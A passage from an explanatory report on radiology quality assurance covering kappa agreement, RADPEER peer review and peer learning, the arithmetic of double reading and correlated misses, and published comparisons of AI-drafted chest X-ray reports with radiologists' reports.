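Researchers usually answer this with kappa, a statistic that measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

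kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 100 misses and each call 20 of them serious. If each picked their 20 at random, both would say "serious" on about 4 cases and "not serious" on about 64, so they would agree on about 68%. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Despite the 74% agreement, the second reviewer calls only 7 of the first reviewer's 20 serious misses serious.

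Radiologists showed little agreement on RADPEER scores in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (Bender, Linnau and colleagues, 2012). The researchers took 25 cases already recorded as discrepancies in a hospital's quality database. They gave 21 specialist radiologists the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the discrepancy, but not the original reports or the names of the radiologists who wrote them. Kappa was 0.11 on the four-point scale and 0.20 when the researchers only distinguished scores of 1–2 from scores of 3–4, the usual threshold for further review.

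In 20 of the 25 cases, the reviewers disagreed about whether there had been any discrepancy. This count may exaggerate how much they disagreed, because with 21 reviewers, one dissenter could be enough to create a disagreement. If each reviewer had a 7% chance of dissenting, nearly 80% of cases would have at least one dissenter. The kappas are stronger evidence that the scoring was unreliable.

Kappa also has a flaw, because it tends to be low when one answer is rare. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covered 401,682 women in the English breast screening programme. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They agreed on 93.6% of first screenings and 97.2% of later ones, yet kappa was about 0.62 for both. Readers recalled fewer women at later screenings, so they would have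 agreed more often by chance. In routine peer review, where almost every report gets a 1, this effect could make kappa very low. It probably matters less for Bender and colleagues' result, because all their cases were recorded discrepancies.

Reviewers who disagree on a grade may often be only one step apart. In *From Revisions to Insights*, radiologists graded the severity of changes to reports. Kappa was 0.35 when only identical grades counted as agreement, and 0.62 when close grades received partial credit. Such small differences may not matter much in a study that averages hundreds of scores, but in a single RADPEER review, one step can determine whether a committee sees the case.

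O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest that a committee will give more acceptable verdicts than a single adjudicator. That seems likely for the cases it reviews, but a committee that reviews only high scores can't correct a reviewer who wrongly gave a 1.

### Why peer review finds so few errors

**A peer reviewer has already read a colleague's report when looking at the images.** To test what happens without that report, Guérin and colleagues put 119 outpatient head CTs at a Montreal hospital back into the next day's work as if they were new. The eight neuroradiologists reading them knew that a study was under way, but not which scans were in it, and they could not see the first report.

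The researchers expected discrepancies in about 5% of cases, but 15.1% had a class 2 discrepancy in a clinically relevant finding. In several pairs of reports, one described the return of a tumour and the other did not. Most of the discrepancies would not have changed the patient's care.

Guérin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues. The pooled rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist could see the first report and 12.1% when they could not. Only five studies were blinded in this way, compared with 43 that were not, and the blinded rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 29.4%.

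Part of this gap comes from how the two methods count mistakes. In a blinded comparison, a mistake by either reader creates a discrepancy, whereas a peer reviewer mainly counts the first reader's mistakes. If both readers are equally accurate, this difference could roughly double the blinded rate, but it would not explain a sixfold gap.

O'Keeffe and colleagues also point out that research studies often include a higher share of abnormal scans and record more kinds of finding. This must explain some of the difference between RADPEER and the 30% figures. It is a less convincing explanation for Guérin and colleagues' result, because their outpatients were randomly selected.

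**Radiologists may under-report errors to protect their colleagues and themselves.** In a survey of RADPEER users described by Radiology Business, 31% said their practices under-reported significant discrepancies, while 44% said they did not. About 52% feared being graded by peers, 35% felt awkward about evaluating senior colleagues, and about 56% worried that lawyers could obtain the scores for malpractice cases.

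These are opinions, but the scores also contain some evidence of leniency. Swanson and colleagues let reviewers add comments to a score of 1, and some of those comments were critical enough to justify a 2. Edmonton's reviewers gave a 2 to only 0.1% of reports, against 1.4–3.6% elsewhere. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that these reviewers also gave a 1 to some reports that deserved a 2. A lower share of difficult scans could also explain part of the difference.

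In *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (Radiological Society of North America, 2018), a radiologist named Broder describes colleagues who skip cases with significant errors to avoid giving a bad score. "You end up with data that shows everyone is doing great", Broder says.

**RADPEER's sample is not random.** It relies on radiologists to score a patient's old report when they read a new scan. Busy radiologists often don't, and O'Keeffe and colleagues think they are most likely to skip complex cases. The sample also leaves out patients who never return for another scan, including those who died.

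Random selection by software solves only part of this problem, because reviewers can still ignore the request. In Edmonton, individual reviewers left between 0% and 74% of their cases unreviewed. Some had good reasons, such as old images missing from the archive. But if 5% of the 536 unreviewed reports contained a serious error, the overall serious error rate would be 1.6% instead of 0.6%.

Swanson and colleagues raised completion from 42% to 76% over a year by sending reviewers monthly reports on their own participation, and the larger programme based on the same design reached 93%.

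**Each radiologist receives too few reviews to reliably show who makes more errors.** If a radiologist receives 300 reviews a year and the average rate of serious disagreement is 0.4%, an average radiologist would expect about one serious disagreement a year, and one who is twice as error-prone would expect two or three. By chance, about one in eight average radiologists would get three or more, and nearly a third of the error-prone ones would get one or none. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that peer review has very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist, which is unsurprising given such small numbers.

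There are reasons for radiologists to review one another's work, but they don't make the resulting error rates accurate. The alternatives to scoring are also poor, since following every patient to a final diagnosis would take years and cost too much, and many findings have no agreed standard of proof. Of the 57 radiologists whose reports the Edmonton pilot mainly covered, 88% thought peer review worthwhile, and 26% said it had prompted them to read up on a subject or attend a course. Robert Pyatt, then chair of the ACR's RADPEER committee, told Diagnostic Imaging that peer review would become "ever more important".

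### From scoring to learning

Many departments concluded that they should stop scoring errors. The alternative is peer learning, in which radiologists discuss instructive cases without grading the person responsible. Drawing on the experience of four American practices, Donnelly, Larson and colleagues argue in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2018) that a programme can't both judge radiologists and teach them, because people who expect judgement hide their mistakes. They also found that arguments about whether an error deserved a score of 2 or 3 crowded out discussion of how to prevent it.

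Peer learning programs get most of their cases from sources that would reveal errors anyway, such as a surgeon's phone call, a pathology result that contradicts the scan, a complaint, or a comparison with an older study. Radiologists label each case a "learning opportunity" or a "great call", meaning a correct reading of a finding that a colleague might well have missed. The original radiologist gets confidential feedback, and the group discusses the best cases, without names, every month or two. If a faulty procedure caused an error, someone takes responsibility for fixing the procedure.

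There is little evidence that peer learning works better. Donnelly and colleagues report that radiologists prefer it and submit more cases as they come to trust it, but they call this experience anecdotal. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation* also cites an increase in error reporting after a change to peer learning. More reports of errors probably mean more openness, but they don't show that radiologists make fewer errors.

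Morozov and colleagues report better evidence of improvement, from a programme that combined grading with teaching. Outside experts graded random samples, and the organisers then offered online courses and seminars on the problems the grading revealed. Clinically significant discrepancies fell from 6.4% to 2.8% in a year. There was no comparison group, and Moscow's hospitals changed other things over the same period, including how they used contrast dye. Still, the result gives some reason to think that departments can both measure errors and learn from them.

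Until the summer of 2021, radiology departments had to run score-based peer review to get accreditation from the American College of Radiology (ACR). The ACR then approved peer learning as an alternative. In ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*, Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who led that effort, says nobody had shown that scoring improved radiologists' performance or measured it validly.

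The ACR still accepts either approach, with very different requirements:

| | Score-based peer review | Peer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Random and representative of each doctor's work | From routine work, conferences and incident reports |
| Grading | Required | Not required |
| Annual figures | Agreement statistics for each doctor and type of scan | Cases submitted and share of radiologists meeting participation targets |
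| Use in judging individuals | Policy for acting on significant discrepancies | Kept out of performance evaluations |

More than half of the respondents to a national survey used peer learning, according to the ACR's *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement* (2023), though enthusiasts for it may have been more likely to answer. Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* reports similar uptake in another survey. In mid-2026, the ACR announced on its *RADPEER* web page a replacement called RADPEER QI, which would keep RADPEER's scores and add tools for peer learning.

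Departments that stop scoring can no longer measure their error rate. If radiologists submitted 20 instructive errors last year and 40 this year, nobody can tell whether they made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them. Donnelly and colleagues accept that departments can no longer compare radiologists' error rates, but they think the old figures were too inaccurate to be worth keeping.

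They are probably right about ranking individuals. A biased rate can still be useful for tracking a whole department if the bias stays about the same. Random sampling also finds errors that no surgeon or patient has noticed, and some of Donnelly's co-authors still think it can help find faults such as inappropriate follow-up advice.

A department needs a random sample to estimate how often it makes errors, but it can find instructive errors faster by looking where they are likely to be. Part of the argument about sampling comes from mixing up these two purposes. Some critics say that RADPEER's samples are not random enough. Itri and colleagues object to random sampling itself, because reviewers spend most of their time on correct reports (described in Radiology Business, *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*).

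### When software wrote the report

Some of these problems are smaller when a machine writes the report. A reviewer who scores a machine's draft has no colleague to embarrass and no reason to fear a bad score in return. Small samples are also less of a problem, because a department can pool all its reviews of one version of a model instead of dividing them among dozens of radiologists.

Reviewers face social pressure again once a radiologist has signed the machine's text, because a bad score for the final report also reflects on the colleague who approved it. That colleague may be more embarrassed by accepting a machine's mistake than by making an ordinary one. Lawyers would be just as interested in the score. Departments that want candid scores should therefore keep the machine's original draft and have reviewers grade it separately.

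Reviewers would still disagree about the grades. In Bender et al.'s study, reviewers didn't know whose reports they were judging, so loyalty to colleagues can't explain why they agreed so little (a kappa of 0.11). Automating the scoring doesn't remove the problem. In *From Revisions to Insights*, a language model also graded the changes to reports, and radiologists agreed with its severity grade about 64% of the time. When they disagreed, the model had more often overstated the severity than understated it.

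A reviewer who reads the draft before the images is no more independent when a machine wrote the draft than when a person did. Reviewers who grade only the drafts they happen to have time for will still get a biased sample.

RADPEER's number is also harder to interpret when software wrote the report. Researchers have applied the scale to machine drafts, but "understandable miss" depends on what a competent radiologist could overlook. A model might find a nodule that most radiologists would miss, then invent a comparison with a scan that doesn't exist. Whether that mistake is understandable matters little to the patient. RADPEER's letter, or a scale like Moscow's, is more useful for deciding whether the draft was safe.

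Peer learning needs adapting as well. Radiologists can discuss a model's typical mistakes and learn where to look more carefully, but they also need to send the cases to the developer. An update to the model could introduce new mistakes, and a department that only collects instructive cases would have no earlier error rate to compare with.

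## How much does a second reader catch?

Peer review usually finds errors after clinicians have acted on a report. In double reading, two people interpret the same images, often early enough to change the patient's care. In studies of independent readers, the second reader caught between about a fifth and just over half of what the first missed. A radiologist who checks a machine's draft is also a second reader but, unlike the readers in those studies, has already seen the first interpretation.

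Four arrangements are commonly called double reading, or something close to it.

| Arrangement | What the second reader sees | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double reading | The images only | A third reader or a panel, in most programmes |
| Review by a colleague | The images and the first report | The second reader, or both together |
| Re-reading by a subspecialist | The images and usually the first report | The subspecialist |
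| Correction of a trainee's draft | The images and the draft | The senior radiologist |

Signing a machine's draft works like correcting a trainee's. One person reads the draft, and nobody else has to agree with that person's decision.

### Two independent readers

Most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel usually decides, a step called arbitration.

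*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covered 805,206 women in England. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman either reader picked out would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, below the first readers' rate. Of the 7,055 cancers detected, only the second reader had noticed 627 (8.9%), or about one for every 1,280 women screened. These cancers were smaller on average and more often confined to the milk ducts, so some might never have caused harm.

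That 8.9% leaves out the cancers that neither reader saw, so it doesn't show what share of the first reader's misses the second reader caught. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counted many of those cancers by following up 99,013 Dutch screening examinations for about two years. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second added 82. Another 6 were found because the radiographer who took the images was suspicious, and 162 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The first reader therefore missed 250 of the 866 cancers, and the second reader caught 33% of those 250.

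Some interval cancers were probably too small to see on the mammogram or hadn't yet developed. If half of them were invisible, the second reader caught 82 of the 169 visible cancers the first reader missed, or 49%.

This Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, without arbitration. The second reader's 82 cancers came with 530 additional false alarms, between six and seven for each cancer. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if they had no second reader to rely on. If the first readers were less careful because a colleague would also look, the study's estimate of how much a second reader adds is too high.

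The choice of second reader also matters. In another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, radiologists detected 37 more cancers through double reading with a consensus discussion, which raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. The two breast imaging specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of those 37 cancers.

Arbitration prevents false alarms but can also dismiss real cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had pairs of readers arbitrate old cases from two London screening centres again. The cases included 352 women whose cancer the programme had detected and whom at least one original reader had recalled. The new arbitrators overruled the recall for about 26 of these women (7%). They knew their decisions could not affect a patient, which may have made them less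 cautious.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of findings. If their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. As noted earlier, real readers share more misses than that. With m as each reader's miss rate and r as the correlation between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the chance of a shared miss if the readers are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two miss the same finding than independent readers would. If both readers miss findings at the same rate m, the covariance is the correlation multiplied by m × (1 − m). A correlation of 0 means the readers' misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same findings.

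If two readers each have a miss rate of 20% and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 8.8% of the time (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.088). That is more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

Dividing by m and rearranging gives the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches:

share caught = (1 − m) × (1 − r)

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, compared with 80% for independent readers.

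A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, and perhaps optimistic. The table below shows the correlations implied by published results. The last row uses Coolen and colleagues' data, and the others use studies in Geijer and Geijer's review. The calculation assumes that the two readers are equally accurate and that a finding counts if either of them reports it.

| Images | One reader finds | Two readers find | Two would find if independent | Implied correlation | Share of first reader's misses caught |
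|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,541 breast MRI scans | 80% | 91% | 96% | 0.31 | 55% |
| Chest CTs of 9 patients with 457 nodules | 64% | 79% | 87% | 0.35 | 42% |
| 100 chest X-rays, for lung cancer | 33% | 46% | 55% | 0.41 | 19% |
| 20 chest CTs, for nodules | 50% | 63% | 75% | 0.48 | 26% |
| 99,013 breast screening examinations | 71% | 81% | 92% | 0.54 | 33% |

The breast MRI study almost exactly matches the worked example. The correlation for breast screening is probably too high, because a cancer that was invisible at the time counts as a miss by both readers. If half the interval cancers were invisible, the correlation falls to 0.38. Several of the other samples are small. Still, the misses don't look independent in any of these results, even though the readers worked separately.

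Counting every finding that either reader reports also adds false alarms. Specificity fell from 88% to 81% in the breast MRI study and from 92% to 87% on the chest X-rays. When the two X-ray readers instead looked at the images together and agreed on an answer, specificity stayed at 92%. But they found only 37% of the cancers, compared with 46% when they read separately, so most of the benefit of a second reader was lost.

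In a 1978 study that Geijer and Geijer describe, eight radiologists independently read 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers compared ways of combining their answers. The best method reduced errors by 37% by giving the deciding vote to a third reader who did not know what the other two disagreed about.

### Why the review's figures range from 0.4% to 22%

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading in ordinary hospital work, excluding mammography, screening and trainees' drafts. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%, and the studies differed too much to combine into one estimate.

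Both extremes come from subspecialists re-reading other radiologists' scans. The 0.4% is the emergency head CT result given earlier. The 22% comes from a children's hospital, where paediatric radiologists re-read 773 examinations that other hospitals had sent with their patients. Children referred to a specialist hospital are more likely to have something complicated, and a general radiologist may rarely see their diseases. Most emergency head CTs are done to answer a narrower question, such as whether the patient has had a bleed.

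The rate also depends on how researchers choose the scans. In two Norwegian studies, second readers made clinically important changes to 14% of abdominal CT reports and 9% of chest CT reports. But the first radiologists chose which scans to send for a second reading, and presumably sent the ones they were unsure about. The definition of an important discrepancy also varies between studies.

Most of the subspecialist studies used the second reader's opinion as the reference standard, so every disagreement counted against the first reader. Some evidence suggests that this was usually fair. Where a final diagnosis later became available, the paediatric radiologists had been more accurate than the original readers in 90% of cases. The equivalent figure for neuroradiologists was 84% in a study of 4,534 neurological scans.

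Geijer and Geijer conclude that hospitals might gain more by sending each scan directly to the right subspecialist than by having everything read twice. They suggest limiting double reading to high-risk types of examination. Norwegian radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations, which by one estimate took 20–25% of all working hours. If the remaining examinations took as long on average to re-read, double-reading everything would require 40–50% more hours than the departments were already working.

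Geijer and Geijer's review contains little evidence on the arrangement most like signing a machine-written draft, in which a second radiologist sees the first report and can correct it before it becomes final. They were most interested in this arrangement, but only two of the 46 studies came close to testing it. In those two, the second reading changed patients' care or treatment in only 2–3% of cases.

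### Seniors correcting trainees

Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, studied reports on 1,250 CT scans from on-call hours at a teaching hospital in Pondicherry, India. Trainees wrote the drafts, and senior radiologists issued final reports within 24 hours. Other senior radiologists then compared each draft with the final report.

The researchers found discrepancies in 175 cases (14%) and classed 75 (6%) as major, meaning they could significantly change the diagnosis or treatment. Of those 75, 41 were RADPEER 3b, the most serious score, and 34 were 2b. Treatment was delayed in 10 cases, but the researchers identified no lasting harm to any patient.

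About 63% of the discrepancies were findings that the trainee had missed or understated. The other 37% were overcalls, such as harmless calcifications described as possible cancer. A senior who looked only for omissions would have missed more than a third of the discrepancies.

First-year trainees' drafts had discrepancies in 18% of cases, compared with 7% for third-years. These rates are approximate because the counts by year add up to only 152 of the 175 discrepancies. The rate also varied by the part of the body scanned. It was 17% for the abdomen, 16% for the brain and 5% for the pelvis.

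The 6% is higher than the 1.8% major discrepancy rate in the study of overnight drafts described earlier, but this doesn't necessarily mean the Indian trainees were worse. Their seniors may have checked more thoroughly or judged differences more severely.

More importantly, the study treats the seniors' reports as correct, so it counts only the errors that the seniors caught. Suppose all 75 major discrepancies were errors in the drafts. The published figures would be the same whether the seniors caught 80% of such errors, leaving 19 in the final reports (a residual error rate of 1.5%), or caught half, leaving 75 (6%).

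The same problem arises when a department counts how often its radiologists edit a machine's drafts. A low rate of corrections could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them carefully.

### Is checking a machine's draft double reading?

The results above show that two people together miss more findings than the product of their individual miss rates, even when they read separately. So if a model and a radiologist each miss 20% of findings, we shouldn't expect the signed report to miss only 4%. Two further problems arise when the radiologist starts from the model's draft.

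A machine-written draft can influence what the radiologist looks for and how long they search. This raises the correlation between the model's misses and the radiologist's. The table shows the effect of this correlation if both have a miss rate of 20% and the radiologist keeps every correct finding in the draft.

| Correlation between misses | Draft's omissions that the radiologist catches | Findings missing from the final report |
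|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 8.8% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% |

Even with a correlation of 0.6, the final report misses less than the radiologist would alone, so the draft may still be worth having. But it would be wrong to approve it assuming a 4% miss rate.

The other problem is that nobody arbitrates when the radiologist disagrees with the draft. In double reading, a finding that only one reader reports goes to someone else for a decision. But a radiologist who wrongly deletes a correct finding from a machine-written draft signs the report without it.

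*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers. They read the mammograms of 220 women with the first reader's marks already on the images. The first reader was either software or a colleague. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second reader found it in only 20 (38%). In another 316 the first reader had marked the cancer correctly, and the second reader dismissed it in 13, all of which the software had marked.

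These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.6, after allowing for the two groups' slightly different miss rates. That is higher than in any of the above studies of separate readers, but the four second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so the experiment can't show how many cancers they would have found without the marks. Some of the 32 cancers that both readers missed must have been hard to see, so the marks can't explain all of those misses.

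Larger studies of breast screening give mixed evidence on whether seeing the first reader's decision influences the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.1 million examinations in England, where some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second and others show it. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. But when the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled 2.3% of women either way, so seeing that a colleague had called the mammogram normal apparently didn't make the second reader less likely to find something.

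This is the best evidence against the worry about drafts, since omissions are the main danger, but it may not apply to machine-written drafts. The first reader calls about 95% of screening mammograms normal, so that label gives the second reader almost no new information. A draft that describes the liver, kidneys and bowel in confident detail gives a radiologist much more reason to move on.

In a Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues also cite, the programme found 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion and 76% when they could. Hiding the opinion was associated with about 30% fewer missed cancers, but also with more biopsies of harmless tissue. The English study, by contrast, found no clear difference in cancers detected, though its centres also differed in other ways.

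The influence also seems to depend on who the first reader is. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with more experienced colleagues. The researchers could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and they found no significant effect on cancer detection. However, if radiologists treat a model the way they treat a senior colleague, they may check it least carefully once it has earned a good reputation.

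A department could restore much of the second reader's independence by having radiologists record their own findings before they open the draft. The English screening system has an optional setting that replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", though the second reader can switch it off. Drafting software could enforce the order by hiding its text until the radiologist has recorded the main findings.

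The correlation might then fall to the 0.3–0.5 typical of two people, or even lower, because models and radiologists have partly different blind spots. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, 4 of the 15 cancers that at least one first-reading radiologist missed were subtle asymmetries, while none of the 8 that the software missed were. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that a machine could be a better partner for a radiologist than another radiologist of the same overall accuracy.

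Reading the images before opening the draft uses up most of the time the draft was meant to save. Suppose a CT takes 12 minutes to report without a draft, 8 for looking and 4 for dictating. With the draft open from the start, the radiologist might look for 5 minutes and edit for 2, a total of 7. With the images first, the radiologist looks for the full 8 minutes, notes findings for 1, and compares and edits for 2, a total of 11. The time saved falls from 5 minutes to 1.

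These times are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off. Three of the four additional minutes go on the longer search, which is what makes the second reading useful. If reading the images first lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3, it prevents about five missed findings in 1,000 scans of which 100 have an important finding. At 4 additional minutes a scan, catching each of those five takes roughly 14 hours of a radiologist's time. That might be worthwhile for cancer follow-up scans, but it is harder to justify for routine X-rays of healthy people.

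A radiologist who reads the images before seeing the draft leaves a record of their own reading. This doesn't provide an arbitrator, but a colleague could use the record to settle any serious differences between that reading and the draft.

### Software as one of two screening readers

The strongest evidence that software can take over part of a second reader's work comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on estimated cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were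 no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

In MASAI, high-risk mammograms still went to two radiologists, so software did not simply replace one of the two readers. Studies of direct replacement have also had good results, but they were not randomised. In Warren and colleagues' study, software replaced the second reader on past mammograms from 45,602 women. Accuracy after arbitration was at least as good as with two human readers. Human readings halved, while arbitrations rose by 53%. A much larger English trial of AI-assisted screening, launched in November 2026, is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

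These results don't transfer easily to written drafts. Screening software looks for one disease and produces a score or a mark, and its developers can adjust the threshold to trade missed cancers against false alarms. A draft covers dozens of findings in prose, with no single threshold to adjust. When screening software disagrees with a radiologist, the programme can record the disagreement and send the case to arbitration, but a radiologist who edits a draft resolves any disagreement alone. An unmarked mammogram means only that the software found nothing above its threshold, whereas a draft that omits a tumour will often state that the organ is normal, and the radiologist can sign that statement unchanged.

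## How do machine-written reports compare with radiologists' reports?

The calculations in the previous section used the same miss rate for a model and the radiologist who checks its draft. For chest X-rays, the best models now do roughly as well as radiologists. In blinded comparisons, where reviewers don't know who or what wrote each report, one leading model made serious errors less than half as often as radiologists did, and another made them about one and a half times as often. Weaker models do clearly worse than radiologists, as did the models in two tests on MRI scans.

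Good comparisons are scarce. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies, 36 of them on chest X-rays. They judged none at low risk of bias and 86 at high or serious risk. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine any two into one estimate. None of the 68 technical studies dealt adequately with failed or unusable reports. A model that produces ten useless drafts in every 100 can look excellent if researchers score only the other 90.

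### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed comparisons. It used chest X-rays from 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with a fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest CT on the same day. Five models each wrote a report for every patient from a single frontal image. Three chest radiologists then rated these reports and the one the hospital's doctors had written at the time, in random order and without labels.

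The main outcome was the share of ratings that were RADPEER 3b, an unacceptable miss that is likely to matter to the patient. The reviewers also judged whether they could use each report unchanged or after minor edits. Each percentage below is based on 1,434 ratings, three for each patient.

| Who or what wrote the report | Median length | 3b | 2b or 3b | Usable unchanged or after minor edits | Usable unchanged |
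|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 words | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 10 words | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 275 words | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 19 words | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 46 words | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 32 words | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% |

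AIRead did better than the radiologists on every measure of quality in the table. MedGemma came close, and the other three were well behind. Clear writing was not a reliable sign of accuracy, since the reviewers found Lingshu's language clearer than the radiologists' even though it had the most serious errors.

The radiologists' reports were extremely short, as is usual in Korea. Such reports leave out anything the radiologist thought unimportant, and a reviewer who disagrees will count an omission. Reviewers also rated all six reports on a patient, so a finding in one report could draw their attention to its absence from another. MedGemma's 275-word reports would have been hard to mistake for a Korean radiologist's, which weakened the blinding.

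A doctors' strike can't explain much of the human reports' 13.9% 3b rate, though Lim and colleagues suggest it may have made those reports worse. Residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024, when trainee doctors across the country walked out and board-certified radiologists had to cover emergency shifts on top of their usual work. According to the paper's supplement, the 3b rate was 13.3% for the residents' reports from before the strike and 15.8% for the board-certified radiologists' reports during it.

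A better objection is that residents wrote about three-quarters of the "radiologist" reports, so AIRead was mostly compared with trainees. On the other hand, some of the doctors may have seen the patient's CT before finalising the X-ray report, which would have given them an unfair advantage over the models.

The other four models were also at a disadvantage. MAIRA-2 can use side views, earlier images and the reason for the examination, but the researchers left those inputs blank so that every model worked from the same single image. They used a small version of MedGemma because the larger version that accepts images was not available when they started. AIRead was designed for single frontal X-rays, and its training data included reports from 11 large Korean hospitals, so it had probably learned the local reporting style. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the models would compare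 elsewhere.

AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, was also involved in the study. In the 2025 preprint, Lim and colleagues disclose that the two senior authors are the company's chief technical officer and its medical director, and that both own shares in it. A researcher with no ties to Soombit.ai controlled the data and did the analysis, which makes it unlikely that anyone adjusted the results. But the two senior authors helped to design the study, and design choices such as the single-image rule can affect which model performs best. The result would be more convincing if a group without a stake in AIRead replicated it.

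### What the CT scans showed

The reviewers in Seoul rated the reports against the X-ray. Lim and colleagues separately checked the reports against the same-day CT, using software to extract the findings from each text. The table gives the number of patients.

| Finding | Present on CT | Reported correctly by radiologists | Reported correctly by AIRead | False reports by radiologists | False reports by AIRead |
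|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (a hazy or solid white area) | 257 | 156 | 200 | 33 | 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 | 138 | 7 | 22 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 | 41 | 11 | 46 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 | 65 | 7 | 89 |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

AIRead found more disease than the radiologists but also raised more false alarms. The balance was good for pleural effusions, with 51 more correct reports and 15 more false ones. It was much worse for nodules and masses, with 18 more correct reports and 35 more false ones. A falsely reported nodule can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

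These false alarms probably had little effect on the RADPEER scores, because a shadow that the software reports as a nodule may well look like one to a reviewer who has only the X-ray.

The radiologists reported an enlarged heart in only 16 of the 75 patients who had one. They probably saw many of the other enlarged hearts but didn't think them worth mentioning in a patient with a fever. If so, part of AIRead's apparent advantage comes from reporting findings that radiologists see but leave out.

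An earlier study of KARA-CXR, also from Soombit.ai, found the same pattern. Hwang and colleagues published the study in September 2025, and it covered 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public set of outpatient images, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The comparison with radiologists' reports excluded the intensive care patients.

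According to AuntMinnie, the seven reviewers judged 88.4% of the machine's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' acceptable as written or with minor revision. They judged that 66.8% of the machine's reports needed no revision, compared with 75.7% of the radiologists'. A radiologist would have had to edit about a third of the machine's reports, though most of the edits would have been small.

KARA-CXR's reports identified X-rays with an abnormality that needed follow-up with a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%, compared with 59.4% and 93.6% for radiologists. If 200 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the software would correctly identify about 162 of them and the radiologists about 119. But the software would also raise about 152 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 51. Whether that is better depends on how much work the false alarms create. A radiologist can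 delete an obviously wrong finding from a draft in seconds, but may have to order a CT to check a less obvious one.

Most of the radiologists surveyed for the study thought the machine's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own. An accompanying editorial placed models of this standard somewhere between residents and board-certified radiologists.

### Nine reviewers at the Mayo Clinic

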